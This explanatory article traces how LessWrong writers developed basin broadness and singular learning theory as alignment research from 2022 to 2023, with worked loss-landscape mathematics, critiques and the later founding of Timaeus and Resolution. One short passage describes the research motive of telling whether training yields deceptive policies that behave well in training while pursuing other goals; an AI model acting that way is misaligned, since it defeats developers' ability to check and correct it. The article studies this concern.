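# How LessWrong writers brought basin broadness and singular learning theory into AI alignment, 2022 to 2023

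## What puzzle were these writers trying to solve, and how did the ideas reach LessWrong?

Basin broadness and singular learning theory are two accounts of why a neural network that has learned from one set of examples also works on others. Basin broadness, the simpler idea, measures how far one can change the numbers inside a trained network before its error rises. Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over some twenty years, replaces broadness with a finer measure. In 2022 and 2023 a small group of writers argued that the geometry these measures describe matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. They published mainly on LessWrong, a discussion site where a good deal of alignment research first appears, and on its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum.

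### Fitting old data and predicting new cases

A network might estimate the monthly rent of an apartment from its floor area, age and distance to the nearest station. The network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how these inputs combine into an estimate. Its loss measures how wrong the estimates are, for instance as the average squared gap between estimated and actual rents over a list of apartments. The usual way to lower the loss is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A computer picks a few apartments from the list at random, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error on them, makes those changes, and repeats the process with a few others.

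A network that only reproduces the list is useless, since the rents on it are already known. The trained network has to generalize, which means doing well on apartments outside the list. Isola (2024), in *Lecture 6* of an MIT course on deep learning, similarly distinguishes the error on the training examples, which training minimizes, from the error over the whole population they come from, which is the one we want to be small.

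Older statistical theory gives reason to worry about overparameterized networks, which have more parameters than training examples. A network with several thousand parameters, trained on the rents of a hundred apartments, can usually match every rent exactly, including any typing errors, and it can do so in many different ways. The perfect match doesn't show which of these ways will also predict a sensible rent for a new apartment.

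In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct labels on a set of training pictures with random ones, then trained standard image-recognition networks on them as usual. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, even though there was no pattern to learn that would apply to new pictures. Networks of the same design classify new pictures well when trained on the correct labels. A guarantee based only on how much a network can fit has to cover both cases, so it cannot ensure good performance on new pictures in either. Something else, in the data or the training method, must favor solutions that work on new pictures. Researchers call such a preference among equally well-fitting solutions an inductive bias.

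### Flat minima

The LessWrong writers began with a candidate explanation based on the loss landscape, which is the loss seen as a surface over all possible parameter settings. With two parameters, the landscape is like a map where each point is a setting and the height of the ground is the loss. SGD moves downhill on this map. The low ground around a minimum is a basin, and a basin is broad, or flat, if the parameters can move a long way before the loss rises.

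According to the flat-minimum idea, a network whose loss changes little when its parameters change should also do well on new data. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½cθ², where θ is the distance from the minimum and c is the curvature. New apartments differ a little from old ones, so the minimum of the loss on the new ones is slightly to the side, say 0.1 away. The trained network's loss on the new apartments is then ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but 0.005 if the curvature is 1.

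The calculation assumes that the shift is equally large in both basins, but the size of the shift depends on the units used for each parameter. If the first parameter is measured in units a tenth the size, its curvature drops from 100 to 1, the shift grows from 0.1 to 1, and the loss on new apartments is still 0.5. Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised an objection of this kind in 2017, a year after Nitish Keskar and colleagues had revived interest in flat minima. The university lecture slides *Sharp minima generalize well* summarize the objection as saying that one can adjust a finished model to change its sharpness by the common measures. The flat-minima idea was therefore already in dispute when it became popular on LessWrong, where Hoogland (2023), in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, still called it "the standard explanation thrown around here".

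A real network has far more than one parameter, and its curvature differs from direction to direction. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature. CallumMcDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, illustrate this with a valley that is steep in one direction and gentle in another, with neither direction lined up with the coordinate axes. The eigenvectors of the Hessian are these steep and gentle directions, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. Where an eigenvalue is zero, the curvature is zero, and moving a short distance from the minimum in that direction barely raises the loss.

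Discussions of broad basins can conflate two claims, which the same authors list one after the other. The first is that training finds broad basins more easily, and the second is that networks in broad basins generalize better. An explanation of the puzzle along these lines needs both claims, and evidence for one doesn't support the other. A researcher would test the first by running SGD many times and recording where it ends up, and the second by comparing the errors of broad and narrow solutions on new data.

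Neither claim was settled when the posts took them up. The argument for the first is mostly about size. A basin twice as wide as its neighbor in each of twenty directions has about a million times the volume, and a larger basin is presumably easier to find. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) relied on a version of this argument, but noted that the effect was "not at all dominant" in very small networks, for unknown reasons. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented under the post, thought some evidence pointed toward the first claim but had not found it conclusive. CallumMcDougall and colleagues offered even less support for the second claim, describing it as a hypothesis that was "floating around".

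Singular learning theory starts from Bayesian statistics, in which learning means updating probabilities over all parameter settings rather than moving one setting downhill. A Bayesian first spreads probability over the settings. Each known rent then shifts probability toward the settings that predicted it well, and the resulting distribution is called the posterior. A region's probability is the sum over all the settings in it, so if two regions fit the data equally well, the larger one gets more, provided the initial spread was even. The first claim is therefore close to true by definition for a Bayesian, but experiments are needed to test whether it holds for SGD.

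In simple models such as linear regression, the posterior narrows to a bell curve around one best setting as data accumulate. This fails for neural networks because many different settings compute the same function. Models with this property are called singular, and Watanabe's theory describes how their posteriors behave.

### Why alignment researchers cared

Two networks can reach the same low loss in training and still act differently in situations that training never covered. This is one of the alignment field's central worries about AI systems that pursue goals, because developers can check behavior in training much more easily than they can check what produces it. Shah's reason for caring about Hebbar's subject was that, if SGD did prefer flat basins, a better understanding of flatness might show what kinds of policies it tends to find, "e.g. deceptive vs not". A policy is a rule for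 acting, and a deceptive one behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal.

CallumMcDougall and colleagues had the same hope on a larger scale. They wanted theories that could answer "What goals is my AGI going to develop", given the network's architecture, loss function and data. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability. But when a reader asked whether broad basins might help align an AI's values, Bushnaq replied that the work was "far off from being able to make any concrete claims" about what training selects for, let alone about goals.

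Statisticians and alignment researchers also use "generalization" differently. To statisticians it means low error on new cases, which a network with a deceptive policy could achieve. Explaining low test error would help alignment researchers only if the same geometry also distinguished between networks with equally low error.

These posts joined an existing discussion in the alignment field. Two alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, had written about the inductive biases of idealized learning processes and what would follow if SGD shared them. This account of their work comes from Daniel Murfet, the University of Melbourne mathematician who did most to bring Watanabe's theory into alignment. He gave it in a 2024 interview published by Filan, *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Murfet added that nobody understands the bias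 of SGD systematically, and that Christiano and Hubinger would both admit how large a leap it is from idealized processes to SGD.

### From a training program to a research organization

Hubinger connects the first posts to the later ones. Hebbar wrote a post under Hubinger's mentorship in SERI MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced researchers. The post, published on 21 May 2022, traced flat basins to networks discarding information that distinguishes one training input from another. Lucius Bushnaq, whom Hebbar thanked for feedback, published the second post with two coauthors on 27 August. It tied broadness to the number and size of the independent features a network computes. The work grew out of a project on modularity, for which the group needed a definition of computations that do not duplicate each other. Hubinger, as a moderator, moved this second post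 from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum.

Hoogland's post followed on 18 January 2023. It came from a later SERI MATS cohort, again with Hubinger as mentor. It opened with the flat-basin explanation, then presented Watanabe's theory as the correction. The acknowledgments include both Bushnaq and Murfet, which shows how the two lines of work met. Hoogland drew heavily on a master's thesis by Liam Carroll and on an online seminar series that Murfet's circle ran on the video game platform Roblox.

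Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, mostly in Japan, had been working on the theory for some time before LessWrong writers noticed it. Murfet, an algebraic geometer by training, told Filan that he had opened Watanabe's 2009 book, thought "that can't possibly be true", and put it away for a while. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was active in alignment, wrote to ask him what the theory could offer the field. Murfet missed the first email, and when Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, he answered "no, I don't think it is useful for alignment".

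Further reading in the alignment literature changed Murfet's mind, as did the steady progress of AI, which made it hard to go on with pure mathematics that machines might soon do for a few cents. By mid-2023 Murfet had sketched a program, later named developmental interpretability, for studying how structure forms in a network during training, by analogy with developmental biology. Murfet called this "quite a speculative proposal", mainly because so little connected Bayesian learning with SGD.

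The longer exposition came from Carroll, whose thesis, *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, dates from October 2021. According to Carroll's *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, Murfet supervised the thesis at Melbourne, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from advanced AI, later funded its conversion into a series of LessWrong posts. *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (Carroll, 2023) began the series on 16 June 2023, and four more parts appeared by 24 June.

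Carroll timed the posts to coincide with a workshop on the theory and alignment that same month, which produced more than twenty hours of recorded lectures. Filan had earlier met Hoogland at a conference and wished him well with his "weird math theory", and he attended the lectures. He recalls that at some point in 2023 the theory was "all everyone's talking about".

LessWrong's vote totals are a rough check on that impression. The figures below are from the site's *Singular Learning Theory* topic page as of 28 September 2026, except the first, which dates from September 2025.

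| Published | Post | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 27 Aug 2022 | CallumMcDougall and colleagues on basin broadness | 36 |
| 18 Jan 2023 | Hoogland's introduction | 215 |
| 1 Apr 2023 | Announcement of the June workshop | 88 |
| 16 Jun 2023 | Carroll, part 0 (overview) | 97 |
| 16 Jun 2023 | Carroll, part 1 | 62 |
| 18 Jun 2023 | Carroll, part 2 | 31 |
| 20 Jun 2023 | Carroll, part 3 | 38 |
| 24 Jun 2023 | Carroll, part 4 | 36 |
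| 12 Jul 2023 | *Towards Developmental Interpretability* | 197 |
| 22 Oct 2023 | Announcement of Timaeus | 188 |

Hebbar's post had 25 points on the Alignment Forum in September 2025, but the Forum keeps its own score, so that number can't be compared with these. Points measure approval and attention among registered users, not whether a post is right, and votes from users with more standing count for more. The introduction and the announcements drew several times the votes of the posts that contain the mathematics, so many more people on the site probably read the theory's conclusions than worked through its argument.

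The research organization Timaeus grew out of this work. In *Announcing Timaeus*, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) wrote that it aimed to make breakthroughs in technical alignment using deep ideas from mathematics and the sciences, beginning with singular learning theory. By late 2024, Murfet and his students were concentrating on theory while Timaeus ran experiments and tried to scale up the tools, as Hoogland, its executive director, told Filan in *38.2 - Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*. Timaeus reported that during 2024 it got its main techniques working on models with billions of parameters.

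In June 2026 the leaders of Timaeus, including Murfet, by then its head of research, joined members of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute to found a larger nonprofit. *Sequent*, by Irving, Alex HT and colleagues, announced it under that name on 10 June. Two weeks later the founders discovered that a startup already used the name and renamed the nonprofit Resolution. Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the new name comes partly from resolution of singularities, the technique from algebraic geometry on which Watanabe's theory depends.

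Singular learning theory is now one of several approaches there. Its proponents write in Resolution's launch statement that the theory might show when to intervene in training to influence a model's behavior, but not what that behavior should be. Funding has grown well beyond a grant for a series of posts. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists $108 million as a base and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

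Part of the new organization's work is on the mathematical foundations. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how a Resolution researcher directed a team of AI agents that wrote a computer-checked formalization of resolution of singularities. The work took about a week and an estimated $135,000 of computation, and the formalization is about 600,000 lines long. The group has since used it to extend parts of singular learning theory.

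## What makes a basin broad, according to the 2022 posts?

The two LessWrong posts of 2022 explain broadness with the same matrix. Hebbar used it to count the directions in which a perfectly trained network can move while its loss stays at zero. CallumMcDougall, Avery and Bushnaq used it to work out how steeply the loss rises in the other directions.

### Counting the flat directions

Hebbar considered a network with one output and N parameters that exactly fits k training examples, where N is larger than k. The parameter settings that give the right output on the first example usually form a surface with N − 1 dimensions, because one equation removes one degree of freedom. Each further example usually removes another, so the settings that fit all k examples usually form a set with N − k dimensions, which Hebbar called a solution manifold. It can have more dimensions if some examples impose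 the same condition.

The behavioral gradient for a training input is the gradient of the network's output on that input with respect to the parameters. It points in the direction in which that output rises fastest. Moving along the solution manifold changes none of the k outputs, so the manifold is perpendicular to all k behavioral gradients. If these gradients are the columns of a matrix G, then rank(G) is the number of linearly independent gradients, and the manifold has at most N − rank(G) dimensions.

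In the model f = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃, the behavioral gradient is the input. Training on the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) fixes θ₁ and θ₂ and leaves θ₃ free, so the solutions form a line. If the inputs are instead (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the second label is twice the first, the gradients are parallel and G has rank 1. Training then fixes only θ₁, so the solutions form a plane.

For squared error, G also gives the curvature. If the parameters move a small step δ from a perfect fit, the output on input i changes by about gᵢ·δ, where gᵢ is the behavioral gradient for that input. The error was zero at the perfect fit, so this change is the new error. The loss is then about the sum of (gᵢ·δ)² over the inputs, and its Hessian at the perfect fit is 2GGᵀ, which has the same rank as G. A direction has zero curvature exactly when it is perpendicular to every behavioral gradient. The curvatures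 are 2, 2 and 0 for the first pair of inputs above, and 10, 0 and 0 for the second.

Low rank allows a large solution manifold but doesn't guarantee one. The loss θ⁴, for example, has zero curvature at its minimum but still rises on both sides. A large manifold also doesn't guarantee good predictions. In the plane of solutions, the extra flat direction comes from a gap in the training data. Because θ₂ can take any value there, the model's output on the new input (0, 1, 0) could be anything.

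Spencer Becker-Kahn, another SERI MATS scholar, commented on Hebbar's post that the dimension count is a textbook result, the submersion theorem. Because the theorem holds for smooth functions in general, Becker-Kahn said it would be surprising if it led to a non-trivial discovery about deep learning. Hebbar hadn't known the theorem's name, and replied that the count was only groundwork for the rest of the post.

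Becker-Kahn also asked when the Hessian and G have the same rank. Hebbar had claimed that they do at any local minimum, but this is false for a network that outputs θ² on a single example with the label −1. Its loss, (θ² + 1)², is lowest at θ = 0, where the behavioral gradient is 0 but the curvature is 4. In the discussion, Hebbar limited the claim to perfect fits, where it holds. The formula 2GGᵀ holds for squared error, but the ranks also agree for other losses that add up a separate error for each output, provided each error has positive curvature at the perfect fit.

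In a longer critique that September, Becker-Kahn added that networks often have many more training examples than parameters. N − k is then negative, so the count gives no information. Hebbar agreed and said the post should have stated at the start that it covered only overparameterized networks.

### Discarded information

Hebbar's more distinctive claim was that information loss makes behavioral gradients dependent. Information is lost when several inputs produce identical activations, the values a layer's neurons pass on, because later layers then can't distinguish those inputs. From that layer on, the network does the same calculation for all of them, so their gradients agree on every later parameter and can differ only on the earlier ones. If this were the main source of flatness, and if SGD favored flat basins, training would favor networks that ignore some of the differences between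 inputs.

Suppose m inputs coincide in this way, and p parameters come before the layer. Each gradient then consists of p numbers of its own and a block of numbers that all m gradients share. The gradients span at most p + 1 dimensions, so they must be dependent once m exceeds p + 1. The post sets the threshold at m greater than p, which is one too low. A network that computes h = wx₁ + x₂ and outputs ch, with w = c = 1, is a counterexample. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give h = 1, and only w comes before h, so m = 2 and p = 1. Their gradients with respect to w and c are (1, 1) and (0, 1), which are independent. Adding a third input with h = 1, such as (2, −1), makes the gradients dependent, because its gradient, (2, 1), is twice the first minus the second.

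The off-by-one error matters less than the size of p. If the rent network has three inputs and 100 neurons in its first layer, it has 400 parameters before that layer's activations, counting one constant per neuron. Dependence is certain only if at least 402 apartments produce identical activations in that layer. It can arise with far fewer apartments in networks of ReLU neurons, which are inactive, meaning they output zero, whenever their input is negative. Small changes to an inactive neuron's incoming weights have no effect. If a whole layer is inactive for two inputs, both gradients are zero for every parameter before that layer's activations, and the two gradients are identical.

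Readers doubted that "information loss" was the right name. Shah's summary of the post described the case where five examples "didn't matter" because the others already imposed the same constraints. A reader answered that this sounded like redundant data, and someone replying in the thread under Hebbar's post agreed that "information loss" was "kinda sketchy". The plane of solutions above supports this doubt. The gradients for (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) are parallel even though the model gives different outputs on them, so it hasn't discarded the difference between them. Hebbar had asked Becker-Kahn for a plausible cause of low rank other than information loss, and redundant examples are one.

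Becker-Kahn worried that the explanation might be circular. If "losing information" just means that the output doesn't change in some directions, the phrase restates low rank without explaining it. Hebbar later gave up the exact form of the claim as irrelevant to practical networks, and judged that the post as a whole had not held up well. A version with nearly dependent gradients still seemed salvageable, though of doubtful value.

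### Features and the size of a basin

Near-dependence produces small but nonzero curvatures, so a measure of broadness has to include their size. Bushnaq had already said in a comment on Hebbar's post that, once the parameters are limited to a plausible range, a basin's volume depends heavily on how steep its non-flat directions are.

The August post by CallumMcDougall and colleagues starts by treating each row of G as a feature, a function of the input that the network uses. A row shows how one parameter affects the output across all the examples, while a column shows how the output on one example responds to each parameter. If the loss is ½(f − y)² summed over the data, the Hessian's entry for two parameters is the product of their features, summed over the examples. This sum is the inner product of the two features, so it is zero when they are orthogonal. A feature's inner product with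 itself measures its size.

The model f = θ₀ + θ₁x has two features, the constant 1 and x. For each of three pairs of training inputs, the table shows the curvatures of the loss at a perfect fit and the region of parameter space where the loss stays below 0.01.

| Training inputs | Inner products: 1 with 1, 1 with x, x with x | Curvatures | Region with loss below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 2, 0, 2 | 2 and 2 | circle of radius 0.1 |
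| −0.1 and 0.1 | 2, 0, 0.02 | 2 and 0.02 | ellipse with half-widths 0.1 and 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 4 and 0 | endless strip |

With the inputs −0.1 and 0.1, the feature x is small, so θ₁ can vary ten times as far and the region is ten times larger. When both inputs are 1, the two features are identical on the data, so raising θ₀ and lowering θ₁ by the same amount does not change the loss, which gives a flat direction. The link between features and broadness holds only near the minimum, where second derivatives describe the loss. CallumMcDougall and colleagues connected their result to Hebbar's by noting that features that depend on the same parts of the input are more likely to be linearly dependent.

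Hebbar's follow-up post, *Hessian and Basin volume*, gives the general formula. The volume of the low-loss region is inversely proportional to the square root of the Hessian's determinant, which is the product of the curvatures. A single zero curvature therefore makes the volume infinite, as in the last row of the table. To avoid this, Hebbar added a constant to every curvature. The constant represents any penalty on large parameters during training and the limited range from which the starting parameters come.

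The same post criticizes published flatness measures for mostly tracking the trace, the sum of the curvatures, because it is easy to estimate. Between the first two rows of the table, the trace falls only from 4 to 2.02, while the area grows tenfold. The trace remains in use. *A Simple Connection from Loss Flatness to Compressed Neural Representations*, for example, defines sharpness as the trace and notes that recent work has found an inconsistent relationship between sharpness and generalization.

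Becker-Kahn objected that CallumMcDougall and colleagues had never defined "feature" and seemed to use the word for any entry in the matrix of derivatives. Their worked example, like the straight line above, was also unusually simple because its derivatives don't depend on the parameters. One of them replied that a feature is a function from the network's input to the activation of some neurons, or of a combination of neurons, as in interpretability research. In a network with several layers, the behavioral gradient shows roughly what an earlier feature would look like if it were in the last layer. The same writer said the mathematics hints that inner products are the right way to measure independence but doesn't derive this.

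Even with this reply, features in the interpretability sense differ from the quantities in the Hessian. In the two-layer model f = abx, the derivative with respect to a is bx, and with respect to b it is ax. The size of each "feature" depends on the other weight, so it can change even when the model's output doesn't.

### One function, many curvatures

The model f = abx, trained on the single point x = 1, y = 1 with the loss ½(f − y)², fits perfectly whenever ab = 1. All of these solutions compute the same function, f = x, but the loss curves more sharply around some than others. The nonzero curvature at each solution is a² + b², which is 2 at a = b = 1 and 100.01 at a = 10, b = 0.1.

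Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that ReLU networks have the same problem. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU layer by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. If the Hessian at a minimum isn't zero, a suitable number makes the largest curvature there as large as one likes. In deeper networks, one can often make many curvatures large at once. So if one minimum generalizes better than another, one can rescale its weights to make it the sharper of the two, and it will generalize just as well as before.

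Measuring the volume of the whole connected low-loss region doesn't help either. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero, so they all count as equally flat. The low-loss region of f = abx also extends forever along the curve ab = 1 and has infinite area.

This objection undermines the measure that CallumMcDougall and colleagues proposed, at least as a property of the function a network has learned, but not Hebbar's count of flat directions. Rescaling changes the size of the features, which the measure depends on. It preserves the rank of the Hessian, so the number of flat directions stays the same. For example, both settings of f = abx have exactly one.

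However, training is more likely to reach some rescaled copies of a network than others. If a and b start from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the starting density at (10, 0.1) is less than 10⁻²¹ times the density at (1, 1). Hebbar's volume, weighted by the starting distribution, accounts for this but depends on which distribution is chosen. Broadness could therefore still predict which networks SGD reaches from ordinary starting points, and even how well they perform. Dinh and colleagues themselves acknowledged that, among the minima standard training finds, the ones that generalize well tend to be flatter.

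Later researchers still disagree about how much weight to give the exceptions to the link between flatness and generalization. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the link fairly robust despite counterexamples, but in the synthetic tasks of *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), both sharp and flat models could generalize perfectly.

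### Tests on very small networks

Hebbar trained networks of about 20 parameters on four data points to see whether training tended to reach the solution manifolds with the most dimensions. Neither the dimension of a manifold nor the simplicity of the computation, which Hebbar had at first taken to be the direct cause of flat basins, was a good predictor of which solution the network reached. In an update to the post, Hebbar reported that the more overparameterized the network was, the less often training ended at a solution with extra flat directions. Hebbar guessed that larger networks have more basins available that are less flat.

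The update also mentions that the networks' "generalization behavior" became more consistent from run to run and looked "very natural", though no simple circuit could model it. "Generalization behavior" here refers to the shape of the learned functions, and the post doesn't report the networks' error on new data. When asked about grokking, in which a network starts doing well on new data long after fitting the training data, Hebbar was fairly sure the framework didn't apply, because it treats training as finished once the training loss reaches zero.

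Another group of SERI MATS participants ran a more systematic version of the experiment during an eight-day research sprint in 2022. In their post, *Broad Basins and Data Compression*, they tried to make precise the argument that a network which stores its training data compactly leaves more parameters free to vary. They trained small networks on XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They trained each network size 150 times from random starting points and counted the near-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian at the end of each run to estimate the dimension of the solution set.

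They had expected most runs to end at the largest possible dimension, but the most common dimension was slightly lower, and solutions of maximum dimension became rarer as the networks got wider. They had assumed that a lower-dimensional solution set attracts a negligible share of starting points, but this isn't always true. With two parameters x and y, the loss x² has a line of minima and x² + y² has a single one, but in both cases every starting point in the plane flows to a minimum.

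*Broad Basins and Data Compression* offers several explanations, none of which the group tested. Training may push many starting points onto a lower-dimensional set. Basins of slightly lower dimension may have more symmetries and so exist in more copies. Random values in the free parameters may also tend to produce high-rank Hessians, which have fewer zero eigenvalues.

The group also suspected a link to asymptotic equipartition, a result from information theory that a reader had also raised under Hebbar's post. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. Yet almost every sequence that comes up has around 60 heads, because there are so many such sequences. Similarly, the flattest basins might each be the largest but be too rare to matter in total. Hebbar thought this was roughly right and said the number of manifolds was the most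 important thing the post had neglected.

A commenter on the XOR experiment questioned whether counting zero eigenvalues measured the right thing, because the walls of a basin matter as well as its floor. A narrow cylindrical hole is harder to fall into than a wide funnel, even if the funnel's bottom is a single point. The commenter suggested comparing all the eigenvalues of the most common solutions with those of the higher-dimensional solutions, to see whether the higher-dimensional ones had steeper walls. Another reader wanted to separate flat directions along which the network's output stays the same on every input, as on the curve ab = 1, from those along which it changes only on inputs outside the training data, as with the free θ₂ in the earlier example.

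Neither suggestion could have made the experiment a test of generalization. XOR has only four possible inputs, and the networks trained on all of them, leaving no unseen inputs to test them on. *Investigating basin volume with xor networks*, from the same program, has the same limit and reports only accuracy on the training data. In 100 runs of a very small network, the largest cluster of final parameter settings consisted of networks that got one of the four inputs wrong. If the clusters correspond to basins, as the post tentatively assumes, then the largest basin contained networks that had failed to learn XOR, although poor starting values may have caused the failure.

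Interest in basin broadness on LessWrong later faded. The retrospective *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* argues that any information the Hessian gives about generalization comes mainly from the behavioral gradients, which researchers already study through the neural tangent kernel. This kernel is the matrix GᵀG, which compares the gradients of each pair of inputs and has the same nonzero eigenvalues as GGᵀ. A commenter replied that the intuition about broad basins was roughly correct but second derivatives were the wrong tool for it, and recommended Carroll's posts on singular learning theory.

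## What did Hoogland and Carroll say singularities add?

Second derivatives can't distinguish a parameter that can vary without changing the loss from one whose loss is, for example, w⁴, which has zero curvature at its only minimum, w = 0. Hebbar had added a constant to the curvatures. In *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Hoogland called this "a dirty, insidious practice", because the zeros show how many of a network's parameters are doing anything. Watanabe's theory keeps the zeros and measures how fast the low-loss region shrinks as the loss limit is lowered.

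### The learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For the loss w², these settings run from −√ε to √ε, so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2). For w⁴, V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4). When ε falls by a factor of 10,000, the region for w² shrinks to a hundredth of its width, while the region for w⁴ shrinks only to a tenth. Watanabe proved that in general V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, up to a constant factor and powers of log ε, where λ is called the learning coefficient.

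| Loss | Perfect settings | Directions with zero curvature | V(ε) shrinks like | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | one point | 0 of 1 | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | one point | 1 of 1 | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| w₁², with w₂ free | a line | 1 of 2 | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂², where the lines cross | two crossing lines | 2 of 2 | ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) | 1/2 |
| w₁² + … + w_d² | one point | 0 of d | ε^(d/2) | d/2 |

The last row is the classical case, in which every parameter matters. In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 and can be much lower. Carroll calls 2λ the effective dimension, so w⁴ has an effective dimension of 1/2. The rank of the Hessian is not a reliable substitute. At the crossing in the fourth row, every second derivative is zero, so the rank would imply that there are no effective parameters, even though the loss rises in almost every direction.

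When the loss is a product of even powers, λ is the smallest value of 1/(2k) among its factors w^(2k). Real losses rarely have this form, but Watanabe used resolution of singularities to show that a change of coordinates can bring any analytic loss (one that equals its own power series near each point) into it. Calculating λ then requires a correction for how the new coordinates stretch volume.

The learning coefficient also avoids the rescaling objection raised by Dinh and colleagues. In the model f = abx, the curvature varied among settings that compute the same function, but λ is 1/2 at all of them. A smooth, reversible change of coordinates changes V(ε) by at most a bounded factor near a given point, so the exponent stays the same. The drawback is that λ doesn't depend on the size of a nonzero curvature, so the losses 100w² and 0.0001w² have the same λ.

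### Hoogland's argument

Hoogland began with the parameter-function map, which in a neural network sends many parameter settings to the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, as do certain rescalings of ReLU weights. These symmetries are generic, meaning they exist at every parameter setting, so they can't make one solution simpler than another.

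Non-generic symmetries exist only at particular settings of the weights. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. Several nonzero weights can also cancel and together act like a zero weight. The network has fewer effective parameters at these settings than elsewhere, so one architecture contains models of many different complexities. Hoogland described learning as "a kind of internal model selection" among them. Solutions at more complex singularities use fewer effective parameters, compute simpler functions and therefore generalize better.

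Parts of this chain have been proven. Anyone can check the symmetries by hand. Watanabe proved that, among regions that fit equally well, a Bayesian learner with enough data gives the most probability to the one with the lowest λ. He also proved that a lower λ means a lower expected loss for Bayesian predictions. Watanabe's results hold for a fixed model as the number of examples grows without limit.

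Reading low λ as a "simpler function" is an interpretation, since λ measures volume in parameter space and depends on the architecture. The claim that SGD makes the same selection is a conjecture. Hoogland acknowledged that the dynamics "may not be exactly the same" but maintained, without proof, that singularities still determine them.

The word "singularity" also caused some confusion. Hoogland used it for places like the crossing in the table, where the set of perfect settings has no well-defined tangent. Carroll applied it to any minimum of the loss when he answered a puzzled reader under *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*. The learning coefficient is defined at all of these minima.

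### Accuracy against complexity

Carroll's post itself, *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, starts from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a classical score for choosing between models. The score is nL + (d/2) log n, where n is the number of examples, L the average loss of the best fit and d the number of parameters. Lower is better. For 61 noisy points from a parabola, a straight line scores 63.1, a parabola 62.8 and a cubic 64.8. The cubic fits slightly better than the parabola, but not by enough to pay for another coefficient. (The post gives a degree-15 polynomial 87.2, having counted only 15 of its 16 coefficients. The correct figure is 89.3.)

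In the BIC, complexity is d/2 everywhere in a model, so a statistician can reduce it only by switching to a smaller model. Watanabe's formula replaces d/2 with λ, which varies from region to region. The free energy of a region, minus the logarithm of its unnormalized posterior weight, is then about

nL + λ log n,

where L and λ belong to the best settings in that region.

The logarithm comes from the volume V(ε). With n examples, a Bayesian can rule out only settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the best. The region's weight is therefore roughly e^(−nL), which measures how well its best setting fits the data, times the volume of settings within 1/n of that best loss, which is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm of this product gives the formula, nL + λ log n. A commenter corrected smaller terms of the formula in Carroll's post, but the correction doesn't affect these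 two.

The same formula gives the result on generalization. A Bayesian predicts by averaging over the posterior instead of picking one setting. The expected loss of that prediction on a new example equals the expected rise in free energy when the example is added to the data. Since the slope of λ log n is λ/n, the expected loss is about L + λ/n. With 10,000 examples, the λ/n term is 0.05 for a solution with λ = 500 and 0.005 for one with λ = 50.

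Carroll's main example has a single parameter w between −2 and 2, with all values equally likely at the start, and the excess loss

K(w) = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴.

The loss is zero at both w = −1 and w = 1. Near −1 it is about 16(w + 1)², so λ = 1/2. Near 1 it is about 4(w − 1)⁴, so λ = 1/4. Each region's posterior weight is proportional to the integral of e^(−nK) over that region, which for large n is about 0.44n^(−1/2) around −1 and 1.28n^(−1/4) around 1. The odds in favor of the region around 1 are therefore about 2.9n^(1/4), or 9 to 1 at n = 100 and 29 to 1 at n = 10,000.

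Here K is the excess loss over the whole population, not just the training examples, so both minima also predict new data perfectly. The example therefore doesn't compare a solution that generalizes with one that has memorized its data. The Bayesian generalization losses still differ, 0.25/n against 0.5/n, but only because the posterior spreads out around each minimum.

Carroll then gave w = 1 a slightly higher loss, to show that a simpler but less accurate region can still have the lower free energy when n is small. If the excess loss is 0.001, then, ignoring constants, this region has the lower free energy as long as 0.001n is less than ¼ log n, which holds until n is about 1,900. Above that, the more accurate region has the lower free energy.

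The constants matter a good deal at this scale. If the shapes of the two basins stay the same, the factor of 2.9 moves the switch from 1,900 to about 3,100. Carroll's own version used an excess loss of 0.1, and numerical integration put the switch at about n = 17. Without constants, the formula gives no switch in that case, because 0.1n is always larger than ¼ log n. With the factor of 2.9, it gives a switch at about n = 18. Carroll warned in a footnote that the formulas were "certainly not an adequate approximation" for this example at low n.

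SGD wouldn't reproduce either result. Carroll told a reader that SGD on this landscape "just gets stuck in the basin it was closest to", and that what changes in high dimensions was an open problem.

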